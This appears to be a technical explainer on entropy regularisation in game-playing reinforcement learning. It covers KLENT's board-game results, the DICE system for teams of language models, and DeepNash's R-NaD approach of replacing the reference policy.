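*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of stability. Its algorithm, KLENT, uses the earlier update with an entropy bonus of weight τ and a penalty of weight c for changing the policy. In a one-round game with c = 1, the policies converged at τ = 0.5 and oscillated at τ = 0.3.

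Matching pennies shows why a threshold like this exists. Near the equilibrium, if both players apply the exact update, their distance from it shrinks only if

τ² + 2cτ > 1

With c = 1, this requires τ > 0.414, so τ = 0.5 is enough and τ = 0.3 is not. A larger c lowers the threshold, but at τ = 0 the condition fails for every c. Slowing the players down therefore can't replace the entropy. None of this involves exploration, because the players know their exact payoffs.

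KLENT's main results are for five board games: Animal Shogi, Gardner chess, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello. Ota and colleagues kept τ at 0.03 and c at 0.1 in all five. They compared KLENT with three versions of AlphaZero, which plan by searching, and with PPO and DQN, which don't. All the methods used the same network architecture and played against fixed, pretrained opponents. KLENT reached an average win rate of 50% after 75 million simulator evaluations, while Gumbel AlphaZero, the best of the other methods, needed 300 million.

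The advantage was largest in Go, Hex and Othello. Ota and colleagues suggest this is because search needs more computation when there are many legal moves. Go has about 42 on average and Hex about 91, but Othello has only 8, so the explanation doesn't fit Othello. They also tested KLENT, AlphaZero and Gumbel AlphaZero with search during play, after 800 million evaluations of training. KLENT won 77% of its games on average and Gumbel AlphaZero 54%, though Gumbel AlphaZero was slightly ahead in Animal Shogi.

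The entropy bonus seems to be necessary for KLENT's fourfold gain without being its source. Removing the bonus made KLENT worse in all five games. In Animal Shogi, the win rate without it first climbed to 75% and then declined as the policy became almost deterministic. But removing the penalty for policy change also made KLENT worse, and so did changing how it estimates returns, especially in Go and Hex. Ota and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to replacing search with a direct formula and to the way they estimate returns.

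The bonus probably helps in these games by encouraging exploration. The players take turns and see everything, so they don't need mixed strategies. Also, with τ = 0.03 and c = 0.1, the left side of the condition for matching pennies is only 0.007, far too small to stabilise that kind of mixed equilibrium.

Ota and colleagues also prove that KLENT converges to a softmax policy in games of bounded length. KLENT values a state by its average Q-value, without the entropy term. Such averaging had several fixed points in the earlier stop-or-continue problem, which had a loop. A game of bounded length never returns to the same state, so the values of states near the end settle first, followed by those of earlier states. In a seven-state counting game, KLENT learned the last states first and matched the predicted policy within 2,000 episodes.

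### Teams of language models

Xie and colleagues use entropy to select an equilibrium. They argue that teams of language models are often unreliable because they could work together in several ways and nothing determines which one they will follow. In their system, DICE, a coordinator sends a short message to three other models, which answer independently. The coordinator then combines their answers.

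DICE has two versions. DICE-PC leaves the models unchanged and learns which generation settings to use for each, such as how randomly to pick words or whether to allow tools. It chooses among them with a softmax over their estimated values. DICE-FT fine-tunes the models with an entropy weight of 0.1 or 0.01 on each token, depending on how uncertain a frozen reference model's prediction is there.

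The theory guarantees a unique equilibrium if the smallest temperature exceeds a constant L, which measures how strongly the agents' incentives depend on one another's policies. But the proof assumes agents that receive entropy bonuses, while the softmax uses Q-values that contain only rewards. The two setups can differ in tasks with more than one turn.

Xie and colleagues estimated L only in a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. They report that the smallest temperature minus L settled at 0.074. This is hard to reconcile with the default schedule, whose smallest temperature is 0.01, because L would have to be negative, and they describe zero as the value for a fully cooperative game. Estimating L on the reasoning and planning benchmarks took too much computation, so they tracked how far the policies drifted instead. It remains unknown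 whether the equilibrium is unique on those benchmarks.

On six of these benchmarks, DICE-PC beat the best prompting methods at a similar model size by 4.3 percentage points on average. DICE-FT beat comparable fine-tuned teams by 8.5 points. The larger figure reflects weaker competition, since DICE-FT averaged 79.8% and DICE-PC 81.2%. DICE-PC's lead was only 2.6 points over a single, larger model that took a majority vote among 64 answers. A breakdown for DICE-PC shows how much of its gain came from other sources:

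| Method | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | 76.4 |
| One model, best of several attempts, same token budget | 77.9 |
| Three agents, fixed settings, one attempt | 78.5 |
| Three agents, fixed settings, best of eight | 79.4 |
| DICE-PC, one attempt | 79.8 |
| DICE-PC, best of eight | 81.2 |

Learning the settings added 1.3 points with one attempt and 1.8 with eight. Even these gains include the contribution of the learned value estimates, so they don't measure the effect of entropy alone.

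Removing the entropy had a larger effect. The Hanabi score fell from 18.7 to 14.3, and accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 86.3% to 80.9%. Three agents with fixed settings scored 84.0% on the same problems, so learning the settings without entropy was worse than keeping them fixed. Again, the comparison doesn't show whether the agents lost a stable equilibrium or just stopped exploring.

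A test that multiplied all the temperatures by the same factor is more informative. The table also includes Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game:

| Temperature multiplier | Smallest temperature minus L (Hanabi) | Hanabi score | Overcooked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.032 | 16.1 | 106.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 17.8 | 109.1 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 18.7 | 110.6 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 18.0 | 108.3 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 15.4 | 103.7 |

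If the estimates in the second column are right, the Hanabi equilibrium is unique in every row, so multiple equilibria can't explain why the score drops at low temperatures. The agents may have explored too little, or learned too slowly, since the guaranteed rate of convergence falls as the margin shrinks. At high temperatures the margin is wider, but the agents play too randomly to score well.

### Stopping at a positive temperature

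None of these studies takes τ to zero. Xie and colleagues say they treat the limit as a link to the unregularised game, not as a target for the algorithm. Gemp and colleagues did lower τ in stages in their annealing experiments, but they did so to compute equilibria.

There is one indirect comparison between a schedule and a constant. The original version of MMD used a custom schedule for its coefficients, and Rudolph and colleagues replaced it with constants. In a check against the original results, they got an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom noughts and crosses (originally 0.15) and 0.20 in a version of dark Hex (originally 0.20). If the check also used constant coefficients, the schedule made little difference after 10 million steps.

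Those figures are still far from equilibrium. In Hex, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, an opponent that earns 0.20 per game wins 60% of the time. A solver that works through the whole game reduced exploitability to about 0.001 or less in both games. But the temperature may not explain the difference, because preliminary tests suggested all the algorithms were still improving at 10 million steps.

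As in the earlier example with 1,000 mediocre actions, even a low temperature can noticeably reduce an agent's expected return when there are many legal moves. If a Hex player at τ = 0.03 has one best move and 90 others that are each worse by 0.1, on the same scale of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it picks the best move only 24% of the time and its expected return is 0.076 lower than if it always picked that move.

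In a game like Hex, the player can avoid this loss after training by always taking the move with the highest Q-value. In games with hidden information, the same rule can fail badly. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who has learned an almost even mix of actions but then always plays the one that looks best will lose every round once the opponent notices.

DeepNash (Perolat et al., 2022) avoids the problem without lowering the temperature. It learned Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, and ranked among the top three players on an online platform. Its algorithm, R-NaD, penalises departures from a reference policy and periodically replaces the reference with the policy it has reached. If the policy and its reference become equal, the penalty is zero and no longer moves the players away from equilibrium.

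In the earlier zero-sum game with payoffs 3 and 1, both players choose their first action with probability 0.25 at the Nash equilibrium. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference, the probabilities are 0.281 and 0.226. Using those policies as the new reference at the same temperature gives 0.247 and 0.246, which reduces the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of more than seven. Each further replacement of the reference reduces the distance by about the same factor.

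The advantage has been harder to see with neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms, and R-NaD usually did worse than PPO, PPG and MMD with constant entropy coefficients. Their runs were short and used small networks, so the result may not apply to training at DeepNash's scale.
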